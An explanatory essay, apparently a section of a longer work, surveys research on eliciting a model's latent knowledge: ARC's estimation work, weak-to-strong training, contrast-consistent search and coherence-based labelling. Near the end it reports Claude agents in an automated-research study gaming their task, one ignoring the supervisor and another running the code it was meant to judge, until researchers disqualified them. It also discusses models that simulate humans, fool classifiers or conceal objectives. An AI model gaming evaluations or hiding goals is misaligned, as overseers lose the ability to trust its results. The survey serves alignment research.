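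But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, so they have no pattern-based beliefs to check. ARC has made progress on networks with two layers, one of them trained, but in 2025 it had not fully solved even that case. Results for language models are less favourable. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described tests on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internal structure estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but not as well as the best methods that used only inputs and outputs.

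*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no good way yet to describe the structure that training creates, and doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot. And an estimate of how often a model does something catastrophic is only as reliable as the program that classifies behavior as catastrophic, which a more capable model might fool.

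The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally hoped for more than estimates of frequency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, its post about the 2022 paper, gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling face. An estimator that could identify why the model predicts this might tell whether someone will really be smiling or someone will have tampered with the camera. This would help with the diamond-in-the-vault problem, where a consistent human simulator passes every test of its answers. But nobody has yet turned ARC's hope into a precise mathematical conjecture, and by 2026 ARC had mostly set it aside.

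## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Developers can also leave a model's pattern-based beliefs unchecked and rely on how its training generalises. They give the model imperfect labels and hope it works out what the task is and does it as well as it can. Similarly, a junior doctor might show an experienced radiologist 100 sorted scans, some of them in the wrong pile, and ask her to sort the next 100. She would understand what the doctor wants and sort them better than the doctor could. But a model might instead learn to sort scans as the doctor does, mistakes included, which would make it a human simulator.

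### A small model supervises a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. These labels contain the small model's mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
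3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student does better than its supervisor. The team measured it by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 80%, then the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (20 of 30 points). A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

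Two thirds may be less impressive in practice than it sounds. Suppose these figures come from 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the student is right on all 600 that the supervisor got right. The student is then right on 200 of the other 400, which is only half of the questions where an overseer most needs the model's help.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

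| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Using models of intermediate size, each trained on the previous one's labels |
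| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The poor result on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer is a concern because developers use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues could not explain why results were so much worse on this task than on the language benchmarks. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

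### How a student can beat its supervisor

A student can do better than its labels if it can't predict the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 scans all show the same kind of tumour, and the supervisor labels only 600 of them "tumour". If the student sees no pattern in the 400 misses, its best guess is "tumour" every time, and it gets all 1,000 right. But if the 400 misses are exactly the scans from patients under 40, the student can learn that rule and repeat every mistake.

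In the experiment, the students' rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so they must have copied some of its errors. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would recover none of the gap. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 points, but a developer needs the correct labels to find that moment.

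The confidence term was meant to reduce this copying. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. Students trained with it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, although the term slightly lowered accuracy when the two models were close in size. The term strengthens the answers the student already favours, so it helps only if those answers are true. If the student favoured the answers people would give, the term would make it more confident in those.

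More recent work tries to get better guidance from the weak model. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of labelling them. Suggesting a useful change can be easier than solving the problem. This method improved strong models on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, but reliable improvement depended on the quality of the critiques.

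### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Developers can avoid a supervisor's mistakes altogether by using no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs in its activations:

1. Write each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
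2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the final word itself matters less.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns an activation into a probability that the statement is true. Choose the probe with the lowest average loss over all the questions.

If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability p and the "No" version probability q, then

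loss = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The second prevents the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, 50% and 50% give 0.25, and 100% and 0% give zero.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the team began each prompt with wrongly answered questions. A model called UnifiedQA imitated these examples, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give.

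The loss does not specify which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one. A bigger problem is that a probe can get a perfect score without detecting truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it can do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 100% to the "Yes" version and 0% to the "No" version when a question has an even number of words, and do the reverse otherwise. Both parts of the loss would be zero for every question, as they would be for a perfect truth detector.

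The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. The probes then did no better than chance at judging the reviews, while many runs of contrast-consistent search identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes found her opinion instead of the review's. The probes may not have represented her beliefs, since they could have got the same result by checking whether her word matched the proposed answer.

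Farquhar's team expected stricter consistency conditions to exclude "Banana" but not Alice. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing many different people's beliefs, and each person's beliefs can be consistent.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole set of examples itself. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to use what it knows without giving it any labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other:

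score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets how much predictability counts. The search for a high score goes as follows:

1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be true.
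4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Keep some changes that lower it as well, but fewer as the search goes on.

Developers then train the model on the finished labels. Without the check for contradictions, the model could mark everything "true", which makes every label easy to predict, and it did so almost every time on the chatbot task.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on given labels |
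|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The given labels were correct, except on the chatbot task, where each came from one human rater. In that task's test, the correct answer was the majority view of four raters. The model therefore predicted typical raters' views better than it did after training on individual ratings, but this doesn't show that its judgement was better than the raters'.

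The blog task comes closest to testing a pattern that people can't see. Five human annotators were correct about 60% of the time, while the model was correct about 80% of the time, using regularities in writing style that nobody had described to it. The researchers could check its answers because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with this method. On average, it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. They designed another task to make the method fail, in which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because that preference was unrelated to what it had learned about good poems.

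### How much the labels contribute

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so those examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it was doing.

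This supports the idea that the model already has the knowledge, and shows that these benchmarks are easy tests of whether a method can elicit it. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples instead of about 2,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained little or nothing. Training on more correct labels probably teaches the model something new, which training on its own labels can't do.

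The follow-up also weakens two of the earlier results. On the blog task, the model was already right about 75% of the time without any examples, so there was little left to elicit. On the misconceptions task, the rule against contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers belonged together. For a question about the biggest European city that is not a national capital, the rule required the proposed answers London, Rome and Saint Petersburg to have the same label. A model that rejected London because it is a capital would therefore have to reject Saint Petersburg too, regardless of how it would have judged that answer on its own.

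Shrivastava's team also had trouble reproducing the original method. When they ran the published code on the chatbot task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, a drop that a developer without correct labels would not have seen.

### Coherent views that disagree

Coherence affects what a model learns from examples. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used the method to label survey questions as a particular group would answer them. With these labels as examples, a Llama model correctly predicted the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents to new questions 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when it saw the groups' real answers. They then changed some of the labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate, and the model's accuracy fell by about eight points.

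These results are impressive, but they also support Farquhar's objection. The same method can produce coherent labels for Democrats and for Republicans, who disagree about many questions, so coherence alone doesn't show which answers are true. The method also brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia on a survey of countries, and accuracy fell for Brazil.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence helps. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and defines the most coherent answers as those with the shortest description under that prior. This resembles learning the prior, except that a model trained on human text replaces the people who judge plausibility. If a misconception runs consistently through that text, answers that repeat it may well count as coherent.

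*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods under less favourable conditions. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt for a maths problem indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions. In another test, the prompt asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

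The methods were also overconfident when a question had no correct answer. They assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to solutions to maths problems. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that one method, which repeatedly fed the model its own predictions, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

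Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and some of their data sets were artificial. But they knew the correct labels, so they could see each failure. They warned that a developer who uses these methods because there are no correct labels may not notice a failure until something goes badly wrong.

### Whether honesty carries over from easy questions

Developers do have reliable labels for easy questions, and honesty learned on those might carry over to hard ones. The same team trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Unsupervised methods scored at most 0.75 when at least 99% of their training examples were safe.

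Remarkably, a probe trained on number comparisons works to some extent on computer commands. But with a model of eight billion parameters it scored only 0.67, and it also followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy. Models seem to represent truth on easy and hard questions in partly similar ways, but not similar enough for an overseer to rely on.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains a model to answer honestly about its own mistakes. In one training example, the model has called cell death from injury or disease "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis". A user asks whether it was telling the truth, and the model learns to say no. This training is meant to make the model answer honestly about hidden objectives too, which it has more incentive to conceal. As with decoders trained on activations, researchers can check those answers only if they planted the objective themselves.

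### Giving the problem to Claude

AI agents developed the methods behind the strongest weak-to-strong result of 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

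One of their methods, which recovered 93%, combines weak labels with contrast-consistent search. The search alone cannot determine which side of its probe means "true", so the method chooses the side that agrees with more of the weak labels. Even poor labels can be enough for this choice. The method then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the label agree.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the team adapted one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method, and suspected that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

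The agents also looked for ways around the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. In coding, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions and receive a score for each submission based on those labels. These scores guided the whole search, so the 97% result shows that good methods exist for this pair of models, but not that anyone could have found them without scores based on the correct labels. The mathematics result is better evidence, because the researchers allowed only the method's settings to change.

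### What the small model can't stand in for

A weak supervisor may be enough because a capable model may already represent what the labels are meant to teach. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing representations the developer wants it to use. The success of random labels supports this argument, as does a finding from the 2023 experiments that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

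But Burns and colleagues pointed out that human mistakes may be much easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes, because language models spend most of pretraining learning to predict what people write, and the students in their experiments had no such practice at predicting a small model's answers. If people mislabel a scan for a familiar reason, a model may already represent that reason. The experiments could therefore make weak-to-strong generalisation look easier than it will be with human supervisors.

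The test tasks were also familiar, since pretraining text probably contains similar questions with answers from people who knew them. A student that beats its small supervisor may be recalling those answers. Knowledge that a model worked out itself and that no text states may be harder to bring out.

The team ran a preliminary check of this with pictures. They used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a model that had already learned from unlabelled pictures with a method called DINO. The student did significantly better than AlexNet, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on having seen human answers in pretraining. But people can recognise what is in such pictures, so the experiment didn't test knowledge that people lack.

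### Testing knowledge that no human has

A better experiment would need a student that learned something from data people can't interpret, such as raw measurements or games against itself, and a supervisor whose mistakes the student could easily predict. Burns and colleagues suggested having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, which would at least make the mistakes human. Some of the supervisor's mistakes should be consistent with one another and common in the training text, so that checking for coherence would not reveal them.

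Somebody must still be able to score the answers. Researchers can use questions whose answers will arrive later, such as the results of future laboratory measurements, or hide answers they already know. Either way, the people developing the training method should not see any scores until they have finished. Otherwise, they could select a method that happens to suit the test, as the Claude agents could.

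An invented language would meet most of these conditions. One team could design it, write a large body of text in it and keep the dictionary secret. A second team would train a model on that text and on English, then supervise its translations with a dictionary that is wrong in consistent ways. For instance, the dictionary might translate each animal's name as that of an animal one step down the food chain. The second team would also need to train the model on plenty of English text based on the wrong dictionary, so that the model could easily predict what its supervisors would say.

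The first team would then score the translations, focusing mainly on words the supervisors got wrong. If the model gave the supervisors' meanings, it would have learned to simulate them, whereas correct meanings would show that it had used knowledge they lacked. But because the designers would be human, their language would probably divide up the world in familiar ways. A model might translate it honestly and still fail with concepts that no person has had.
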